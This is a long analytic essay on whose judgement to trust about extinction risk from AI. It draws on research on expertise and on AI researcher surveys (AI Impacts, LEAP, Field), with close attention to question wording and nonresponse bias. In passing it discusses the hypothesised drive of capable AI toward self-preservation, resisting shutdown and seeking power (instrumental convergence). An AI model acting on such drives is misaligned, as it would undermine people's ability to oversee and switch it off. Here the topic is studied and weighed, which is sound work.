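People can also know a great deal about a subject and still judge it badly. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that professionals' intuitions are often wrong. Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. The two psychologists studied together when people should trust an expert's intuition. They expected to disagree, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that they mostly agreed on two conditions.

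1. **A regular environment.** The situation has to contain cues that reliably go with what happens next.
2. **A chance to learn it.** The expert needs long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because the price already reflects any public information that would help. So do experts who make long-range political forecasts. Kahneman and Klein cite Tetlock's long study, in which highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

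Predicting next year's scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems used to compare models, satisfies the conditions fairly well. Scores tend to rise with computing power and training data, researchers can look up last year's figures, and they get a numerical result within 12 months. Someone who makes 20 such forecasts a year will have 100 results to learn from after five years. A new technique can still cause a sudden jump, and test questions sometimes leak into the training data, but people can develop skill despite some uncertainty. Kahneman and Klein give the example of poker, where good players can't win every hand but do get better at spotting favourable bets. The researcher needs to write her forecasts down, because it is easy to believe afterwards that she expected whatever happened.

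Predicting the outcome of building superintelligence meets neither condition. Nobody has seen superintelligence built. People can compare it with earlier technologies, or with what happened to other species when humans arrived, but they disagree about which comparison is relevant. Forecasters would get feedback only once, and in the worst case nobody would be left to learn from it.

Weaker AI systems already provide some feedback, but it could be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them and made his own predictions come true. A developer who has controlled ten generations of weak systems could become confident in methods that only work on weak systems. A safety researcher who designs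 tests to provoke bad behaviour could make the opposite mistake and overestimate how badly systems will behave.

Expertise is usually "fractionated", in Kahneman and Klein's term, meaning that professionals are skilled at some tasks but not at others that look similar. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. People often don't notice where their skill ends, and Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. An AI scientist could therefore be equally confident about benchmarks and extinction but reliable only about benchmarks. Katja Grace's 2016 survey, as Alexander recalls in *Through a Glass Darkly*, asked 352 leading AI scientists questions that ranged from when AI would fold laundry to whether it would kill all humans. Unlike their laundry forecasts, their extinction forecasts may never be clearly shown to be right or wrong.

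Kahneman and Klein's conditions, however, apply to intuition, meaning judgements that come to mind without visible steps. An engineer can calculate that a new kind of bridge will collapse even if nobody has built one before, and other engineers can check her working. An argument for danger from superintelligence can likewise be sound without any earlier cases. But some of its steps can't be calculated. Nobody can work out how firmly training fixes a goal in a system far more capable than today's, so people rely on intuition. The conditions therefore count heavily against percentages such as Hinton's 10%, and much less against the reasoning.

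### Doing the work and discussing it

The sociologists Collins and Evans argue in *Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) that people can judge a science without doing the work themselves. They separate people with no expertise from two groups who have some. People with contributory expertise know enough to add to a science, and people with interactional expertise know enough to discuss it competently with those who do. People often dismiss a philosopher or an activist who talks about AI because he has never trained a model, which assumes that only people who do the work can judge the field.

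Collins had learned this during years of fieldwork among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he got into a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the largest such project. Collins said that the team didn't yet understand the noise in its small prototype well enough to build the full-sized detectors. He had never built a detector and was taking his case from a disaffected LIGO scientist, but he could follow Barish's answers and press him on them. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) make the bolder claim that a person can learn a field's language so well that no test in words alone would distinguish them from a practitioner, though they admit that this may be wrong. They also warn against using the term "interactional expertise" to let people into technical debates without first showing that those people have it.

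Credentials don't settle who is an expert either. After fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated hills in Cumbria, government scientists were reluctant to take advice from local sheep farmers. The farmers knew how the sheep behaved and where the rainwater went, and Collins and Evans count them as contributory experts who in some respects knew more than the scientists.

Superintelligence has no contributory experts. Collins and Evans's model case of contributory expertise is the ability to perform experiments in a specialised science, according to a 2008 American Scientist review of their later book, and nobody can experiment on a superintelligence. There are contributory experts on neural networks, viruses and arms control. Anyone who wants to judge the whole argument needs to be able to talk competently with most of these experts, and a philosopher who has done the reading and can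 do so might be as well placed as an engineer.

A reviewer in Physics World raised a strong objection. The reviewer would rather have a gravitational-wave paper refereed by a physicist from another branch than by a sociologist who could pass for a specialist in conversation, because the physicist knows from experience how to handle instruments and data. Collins and Evans allow for something like this, which they call referred expertise. The manager of a large scientific project may never have worked in most of the fields she coordinates, but she has done research in a related field and knows what research involves. By the same reasoning, someone who has trained neural networks for 30 years may notice that an argument about AI goals is unrealistic when a philosopher who can discuss the field fluently does not.

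### When a deep learning researcher talks about extinction

Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether AI might kill everyone. Both are among the world's leading experts on deep learning, but it's much less clear that either is an expert on human extinction.

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) defines an epistemic trespasser as an expert in one field who passes judgement in another where he lacks the evidence or the skills to do it well. Its main example is Linus Pauling, a chemist who won two Nobel Prizes and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Trespassing is harder to notice when a question needs evidence from several fields. Ballantyne calls these "hybridized" questions and gives the example of why the dinosaurs went extinct, which draws on geology, palaeontology and climatology. Whether AI could kill everyone is also a hybridized question,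 because the answer depends on biology, security and politics as well as machine learning.

Ballantyne thinks that an expert who realises he is trespassing should become less confident unless he has a good defence, and he considers three.

- **The other fields have nothing relevant to add.** This is hard to believe here, since somebody has to know whether an engineered disease could reach everyone.
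- **The expert's own field settles the question.** Hinton and LeCun have known the evidence from deep learning for decades, and they reached opposite conclusions.
- **The expert's skills transfer.** Ballantyne cites experiments in which skills transferred badly. Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school. When researchers asked pupils the age of a ship's captain who had 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, about three quarters of them gave a number.

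None of these defences works well for Hinton or LeCun, so by Ballantyne's rule both should be less confident in their views about extinction. For LeCun, that would mean being a little worried. Whether Hinton should raise or lower his 10% estimate depends on where someone without special knowledge should start. If that is near 1%, because humanity has survived every earlier technology, he should lower it. If it is near 50%, because nobody has ever shared a planet with a superintelligence, he should raise it.

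The rule also assumes that the field belongs to somebody. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The question is particularly awkward for superintelligence, because most of the subject lies outside the field of anyone who gives an opinion on it. If trespassers had to keep quiet, nobody could warn or reassure the public.

Ballantyne suspects that people must trespass to answer most important questions, and he suggests that they test their answers on colleagues from the other fields. He also allows experts to make conditional claims. For example, Hinton could say that if a system became far more capable than its supervisors, present training methods wouldn't guarantee that it obeyed them, and leave it to others to say what the system could do next. Levy and Varley are more permissive in *Mind the guardrails*, where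 they argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. But they think a justified trespasser must also know whom to defer to and how, which involves taking other people's opinions and the shape of existing debates very seriously.

Collins and Evans wrote in 2002 that scientists have nothing special to offer on technical decisions outside their own specialisms. That seems fair when a deep learning researcher talks about how a disease spreads, but too harsh when he talks about whether training can give a machine safe goals, which is close enough to his own work that his experience should count for something. Collins and Evans also observe that scientists just outside a specialism tend to be more certain about it than those inside, who keep hearing the counter-arguments. That is a reason to be wary when a deep learning researcher calls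 the safety problem either easy or hopeless.

Their test for interactional expertise could be applied here too. Hinton and LeCun could each talk with safety researchers, biologists and security specialists, who would then report whether he understood their work. No one has reported trying this, and a short television interview is a poor substitute. Until someone tries it, an outsider should give both men a lot of weight on how neural networks learn and what the networks might soon do, and some weight on harmful goals, but should treat their views on extinction itself as guesses by very intelligent people.

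### Security specialists and the long-term future

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people in the debate have consulted the wrong experts. In a 2023 Bloomberg column, excerpted in his Marginal Revolution post *Who are the real AI experts?*, he writes that national security specialists deal with dangerous risks all the time and have studied how destructive acts spread through a society. He asks how many of them have resigned to warn the public about AI, and says he hasn't seen a flood of protests. He adds that they may be used to living with serious risks.

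Cowen is right that these people are relevant, because they know more than machine learning researchers about containment and hostile opponents, which matter a great deal to the fifth premise. But the inference from their silence is weak, since they may have been silent only because they hadn't examined the question.

How much security specialists' silence should count as evidence depends on whether they have studied the arguments. Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance that the danger is serious. If few specialists have studied the arguments, they might stay quiet 95% of the time if there were no serious danger and 90% of the time if there were. Their silence should then lower the 10% to about 9.5%. If they have studied the arguments for years, they might still stay quiet 95% of the time if there were no serious danger, but only 30% of the time if there were. Their silence should then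 lower the 10% to about 3.4%. Cowen doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. He also sets a strange standard, since a worried official might well think she could do more good by staying in her job, and one with secret information couldn't explain her reasons.

These specialists may also not be very good at this kind of prediction. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau that listed intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists among the professions whose experienced members perform poorly. Analysts get useful feedback on their short-term judgements about a conflict, but feedback on their long-term judgements is late, sparse and ambiguous. AI was a new danger with no past cases, so they had even less to learn from.

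Cowen also argues that people's views on AI mostly rest on their priors, the general beliefs they held before they looked at the evidence, because they have nothing else to rely on. His own priors include that decentralised societies are fairly robust, that national rivalries will always exist, that intellectuals too easily talk themselves into expecting doom, and that intelligence is far from the dominant factor in social affairs. He then asks who the experts are on whose priors are more realistic. He means this as a hard question, but it can be partly answered. Historians and economists can study how societies cope with shocks, and political scientists can study how much clever people get their way. They can check several of Cowen's priors and several of his opponents', though they can't settle the argument.

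Cowen has also told people who predict ruin from AGI to publish peer-reviewed papers with models, and to rely less on blogs and podcasts. That would expose mistakes and might slowly create the missing discipline. But a journal editor would still have to choose reviewers. If she sent a paper to two machine learning researchers, they could check its account of training but might miss a basic error about arms races.

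Some people make a similar case for experts on humanity's long-term future. The claim that superintelligence will probably end or transform civilisation is about the future as well as AI, and it conflicts with many other things that intelligent people believe about the future. On this view, asking only AI specialists would be like asking only Bible scholars, and not scholars of other religions, whether the Bible describes God correctly. This is a reasonable point, and including these experts would bring in people who know how often earlier generations expected the world to end.

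It is hard to say who the experts on superintelligence are. Politicians, historians, economists, philosophers and superforecasters are all candidates, and nobody has a tested record of predicting the next century. The choice of whom to include also has a large effect on the result. *Is my view contrarian?* illustrates this problem with atheism, asking whether the relevant experts are the academics who specialise in arguments about whether a god exists. People who take up that subject are more likely than most to have already been religious. Similarly, AI safety researchers will be more worried than machine learning researchers, and historians might be less worried than either, partly because most of them have never had a reason to read the arguments about superintelligence.

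## What do AI researchers say when they are surveyed?

Survey organisers can write to everyone in a well-defined group and count all the answers, whereas newspapers choose which experts to quote and the organisers of open letters choose whom to approach. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four such surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences.

AI Impacts conducted the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. In the combined forecast, there is a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042.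 Both numbers depend heavily on how AI Impacts worded its questions, and the 90% of people contacted who did not respond might have answered differently.

### Four surveys in eight years

The 2042 date is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are supposed to ignore tasks such as sitting on a jury, where being human is an advantage, and to judge whether machines could do the work, whether or not anyone would use them for it. HLMI could fall well short of superintelligence, because a machine only slightly better than people at everything would qualify.

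*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives most of the figures for the first three surveys, and Portfolio gives those for the fourth.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds of HLMI by | Even odds of full automation of labour by | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | above 15% | 2061 | 2136 | not asked |
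| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

(AI Impacts' website calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time. Its own 2023 survey was much larger.)

Through 2022, AI Impacts sent its survey to researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and contacted about 20,000 people. The NeurIPS and ICML researchers in the 2023 survey answered very similarly to the other respondents, which suggests that widening the pool did not change the results much.

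The expected date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then became 13 years earlier over the next 14 months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay, became one year earlier on average. AI Impacts had also asked about 18 of these tasks in 2016, and the 2023 respondents expected 15 of them to take longer than the 2016 respondents had.

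In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. Grace's team thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who work on the most advanced systems, because those companies publish less than they used to.

Interviews don't fill this gap very well. The nonprofit Palisade Research recently published conversations with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje* reports that Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts, and that Palisade admits safety staff are overrepresented.

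### Every task and every job

AI Impacts also asks about the full automation of labour, which it defines as the point at which people could build machines that do every job better and more cheaply than human workers. Jobs consist of tasks and HLMI could do every task, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet in 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. The gap was 104 years in 2022 and 56 years in 2024.

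Grace and her colleagues say they don't know why. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so some of the others may have allowed for a war or a collapse. Before giving a date for full automation, people also had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about these jobs first may have led some of them to add a few decades to their estimates.

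The preprint of the same paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), adds two more guesses based on trial runs of the questions. People may think of jobs as including physical work but of tasks as mental. They may also give the date when employers will actually replace everyone, despite instructions not to.

The format of the question also affects the answers. AI Impacts asked a random half of its respondents by what year the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% or 90%. It gave the other half a set of years and asked for the chance of HLMI by each. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that, in the raw answers, the first group typically said the chance would reach 50% in 20 years. The second group typically gave a 30% chance within 20 years, and reached 50% only when asked about 40 years.

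AI Impacts got the published date of 2047 by fitting a curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves across both formats, and finding the year when the average reached 50%. A typical respondent did not give that date, and other ways of pooling the answers give other dates. Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and jobs and got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073, and an 80% chance by 2103. His figures also show how much researchers disagreed. A quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

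Adamczewski also found evidence that the HLMI date had received far more coverage than the date for full automation, so people who follow AI in the news have mostly heard the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question.

The wording of the question affects the answers so much that a single date, such as 2047 or 2042, is a poor summary of when researchers expect human-level machines. The trend is better evidence, because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical. Between 2022 and 2024, the HLMI date moved 18 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 66 years earlier. Respondents who chose between fixed dates in 2023 also gave an earlier answer than the whole 2022 sample, even though that format produces later dates.

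### From human level to danger

Some of the survey questions correspond to premises of the argument for danger. On amplification, AI Impacts asked about the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), half of the respondents in 2016 thought this argument was unlikely to be broadly correct, and the other half gave it about an even chance or better. The median answer in 2022 and 2023 was about an even chance, which Grace and colleagues report as unchanged from 2016. Researchers took Good's idea of an intelligence explosion seriously in all three surveys, but the typical respondent did not expect one.

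In 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession two years after HLMI, and a 60% chance after 30 years. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the results, calls the 10% senseless, arguing that a machine that does everything better than a person is already vastly better. This seems too harsh, because a machine that does every job 5% better and 5% more cheaply would count as HLMI but might not improve quickly. The commentary's stronger criticism is that respondents' answers about AI in 2043 are inconsistent, since some of the listed abilities imply others.

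Those questions about 2043 covered 11 traits that the best AI systems might have by then. The only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not was that some systems would take actions to attain power. This is also the trait most relevant to whether superintelligent systems would have harmful goals. Stuart Russell's main worry is that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Still, 54% of respondents thought this was a very important problem or among the most important in the field, though most of them didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

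### What the extinction questions ask

In 2023 AI Impacts asked everyone it surveyed to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% between five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". It then asked each person one of three questions that were more direct. The general version was how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version specified human inability to control AI systems as the cause, and the third was the same as the general version but with a limit of 100 years.

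| Question in 2023 | People who answered | Median | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

When people write that "between 38% and 51%" of researchers gave at least a 10% chance, they are quoting the lowest and highest figures in the last column. Some of the differences are reasonable, since a disaster within 100 years is less likely than one at any time. The 38% may also be lower because people had to divide 100% among five outcomes, and someone who expects humans to live comfortably under permanent machine rule might have called that "on balance bad".

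The answer about loss of control is harder to defend. Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Different people answered the two questions, and a gap of four percentage points between groups of this size could be chance. Naming a cause may also have made the disaster easier to imagine.

The median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10% in 2024, but it would be misleading to say that researchers' fear "doubled". The table also shows that, across the three direct questions, the share of respondents who gave a chance of 10% or more rose only from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as slightly more than half of them choose 10% or more. The 2024 mean was 18%, much higher than the median, because 26% of respondents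 gave a chance of 25% or more.

None of these figures is an estimate of extinction alone. Grace admits in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a long reply to critics that she published in October 2025, that it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction and how much for other terrible outcomes. Some respondents commented that they had other outcomes in mind. She accepts that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead. She doesn't think this matters for many purposes, which is fair if the question is whether AI could permanently ruin humanity's future, but it matters a lot when comparing the survey with Hinton's answer about AI killing everyone.

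In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. This overlap made up about a third of all respondents, whom a journalist could accurately describe as either hopeful or alarmed. Similarly, 59% of the respondents who thought bad outcomes were more likely gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

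AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about AI came from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Still, 70% of respondents in 2023 wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, compared with 49% in 2016. Respondents disagreed about how fast AI should develop. In 2024, 34% said they would be most optimistic if progress were faster, 34% if it were slower and 29% if it continued at its current speed.

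Most AI researchers worry more about other risks than about extinction. In 2024, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said so about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because people can rarely think about a risk and still want protection against it.

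### The people who didn't answer

Nonresponse bias is the error that occurs when the people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. In 2022, 17% of the people AI Impacts invited took part in its survey. If half of the respondents held a certain view, that half would be 8.5% of everyone invited. Without some assumption about the nonrespondents, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 8.5%, if none of them held the view, to 91.5%, if all of them did.

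If a fraction *r* of the people invited reply, and a fraction *p* of those who reply hold a view, the share of all invitees who hold it lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). The width of this range depends only on the response rate. AI Impacts got almost four times as many respondents in 2023 as in 2022, but the range became slightly wider because the response rate fell to 15%. In 2024, 10% of the people invited replied, and 51% of those gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, so the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

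The researchers who didn't respond are unlikely to all think alike, so the true share is probably far from either extreme. But smaller differences between respondents and nonrespondents would also matter. If half of the 17% who responded held a view, and nonrespondents were half as likely to hold it, about 29% of the whole group would hold it.

In 2023, 58% of the people who answered the question about HLMI, more than 1,500 published AI researchers, gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. That count holds whatever the nonrespondents think, so the worry isn't confined to a few eccentrics. The survey can't show that most researchers share it, because the nonrespondents may think differently.

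AI Impacts did more than most survey organisers to keep worried people from being overrepresented among respondents. It offered respondents about $50, sent several reminders, and told them only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". People who opened the survey could look at three pages before they had to answer anything, and extinction came up only on the third. About 15% of those who looked at questions left without answering. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so very few can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

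Grace also checked whether some groups were less likely to respond. Women were about two thirds as likely to respond as the average person invited, and they expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond. They tended to expect HLMI earlier and gave higher chances of catastrophe, so their lower response rate slightly biased the results toward later HLMI and lower chances of catastrophe.

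Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. If an excess of worried enthusiasts had raised the overall median, this group's median should have been lower. Only about 10% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found that many AI experts know little about the main safety concepts.

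This is good evidence that the survey didn't attract too many worried people, but weaker evidence that it didn't put off scornful ones. A researcher who considers all speculation about future AI a waste of time may delete the email, and then he won't appear among the respondents who have thought little about the subject. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only 12 used it, and two said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Grace thinks reasons of this kind could account for at most about 10% of nonrespondents. If they did, and if all of those people would have put the risk below 10%, the 47% on the general question in 2023 would fall to about 43%. The result would stand, but 12 replies are very weak evidence for Grace's estimate.

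### What the critics say

The best-known criticism is of the claim, which spread after the 2022 survey, that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. "Do half of AI researchers believe…", a post in the AI Guide newsletter, questioned it. Only the 2022 question about loss of control had a median of 10%, and 162 people answered it, so "half of AI researchers" meant about 80 people who had chosen to take the survey.

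Grace rightly replies that critics often misunderstand why so few people answered each question. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the 162 were a random sample of all the respondents, and nearly everyone else answered a different question about extinction. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is tolerable. The claim about "half of AI researchers" is still flawed because it generalizes from the respondents to the whole field and uses the wording that produced the highest result.

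Critics also suspect that people who write "5%" mean something far smaller. In a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were almost a million times lower than those of people who had answered in percentages. Grace answers that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would more naturally have written 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave numbers well above 5%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express tiny ones. Her argument is plausible, and AI researchers are used to working with numbers. But nobody has tried the experiment on them, and AI Impacts could easily give a random tenth of its next sample the "1 in X" version.

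Others see a possible source of bias in the funding for the 2023 survey, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Grace says that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias only to introduce it elsewhere. AI Impacts has also published its questions and anonymised data, which lets sceptics such as Adamczewski analyse the results differently.

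Surveys by other teams have produced lower figures, though with different questions. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, in which about 20% of invited researchers took part and the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only about 5% of the people in that field took part, so nonresponse bias is an even greater concern. Still, no survey of any size has found that specialists consider the risk negligible.

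Grace says that the forecasts are useful because people had often assumed that nobody who works in AI was worried, and the surveys show that this is wrong. She doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same panel of experts about AI and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. LEAP can therefore track how the same people change their minds, which AI Impacts can't do because it surveys a new list of authors each time.

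In spring 2026, LEAP asked when AGI would arrive. Its definition required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because these dates assume that AGI arrives this century, they aren't comparable with AI Impacts' 2042. Someone who gave both of the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%.

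Superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts predicted. So if superforecasters are less worried about AI, it isn't because they expect slower progress.

The experts disagree widely. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the panel's first results, writes that the most optimistic quarter gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less. He also writes that the average expert saw only a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, which repeats a mistake from the panel's first report.

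LEAP described several scenarios for AI in 2030. Nobody can measure objectively which of them has come true, so LEAP asked its panellists to predict what share of the panel would pick each scenario in 2030 as the closest match. On average, they predicted that 23% would pick the rapid-progress scenario. LEAP's report presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress.

An expected share is different from a probability, as an election shows. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 23% of the vote may think she has no chance of winning. Similarly, panellists might all have been certain that AI would be at a middling level in 2030 and that 23% of their colleagues would call it rapid anyway. Or they might have seen a 46% chance that half the panel would pick the rapid scenario and a 54% chance that nobody would. Both beliefs give an expected share of 23%. The answers are therefore consistent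 with any probability from zero to 46% that at least half the panel will call progress rapid. The share and the probability would be equal if the panel were certain to be unanimous, but a panel that disagrees this much now is unlikely to be unanimous in 2030.

A blogger who writes as titotal helped expose the mistake, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and announcement, as the comments under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* show. But Wladawsky-Berger's December 2025 summary still presents the 23% as a simple probability, and people who copy it are unlikely to look up the original question.

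### Catastrophes of different sizes

In June 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of risk from AI. Its results sound far more alarming than those of AI Impacts or LEAP. The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if no further measures are taken against them, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts were estimating the risk by 2030.

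In this study, "catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. A single bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses, so the experts were estimating something much more likely than extinction. Several of the risks they rated highest, such as inequality and unemployment, could happen without superintelligence. All of the experts specialised in assessing AI risk, so they were more likely than other researchers to consider it serious.

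The team used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. They ran three rounds in late 2025. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and experts can learn from one another's reasons. However, the 272 experts' final answers are no longer independent, because a persuasive but wrong argument in the first round could have misled many of them at once.

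The researchers warn readers not to combine the risks into one figure. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. But the risks overlap. A cyberattack by a government that used AI to seize power could count under weapons, power centralisation and dangerous capabilities, so adding those risks together would count the same disaster three times. The experts thought only five of the risks would stay above 10% with cost-effective precautions.

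All these surveys leave out people who think nobody can give a sensible number. When the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet surveyed 50 Nordic researchers, one group declined to estimate the risk. A median can't include them, and it would be wrong to count them as either worried or calm. Hinton said much the same about the risk being impossible to estimate before he gave Derbyshire his 10%. If he hadn't given a number, a median would have excluded him too, even though he would have been just as worried.

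## Does it matter that those who know the arguments worry more?

A survey median gives equal weight to researchers who have studied the arguments for danger and those who have never heard of them. Many worried people think this is a mistake. They believe most calm AI researchers are calm because they haven't read the case for worry, so outsiders should listen to the ones who have. Sceptics answer that few people read much about AI risk unless it already worries them.

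Severin Field surveyed 111 graduate students and published authors while he was a fellow at ERA, a Cambridge programme for AI safety researchers. His paper, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. The link between knowledge and worry is weaker than his summary suggests, and it could arise even if the arguments were bad.

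### Field's survey

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers who had taken part in his fellowship programme. He asked how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. He estimates that about 10% answered.

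One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals are. A machine with the goal of selling shoes and one with the goal of proving theorems will both do better if nobody switches them off, and both can use more money and computing power. This matters because it supports the premise of harmful goals without assuming that anyone builds a machine with cruel goals.

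At least 37% of Field's respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, although he writes in his abstract that only 21% had. His detailed results show that 21% knew the concept fairly well or well and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. The true figure is probably higher than 37%, because some of the 63% had also heard of the term.

The answers to the nine statements fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect drives for self-preservation and control to emerge, and to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. But many people held views from both clusters. For example, 77% agreed that technical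 researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

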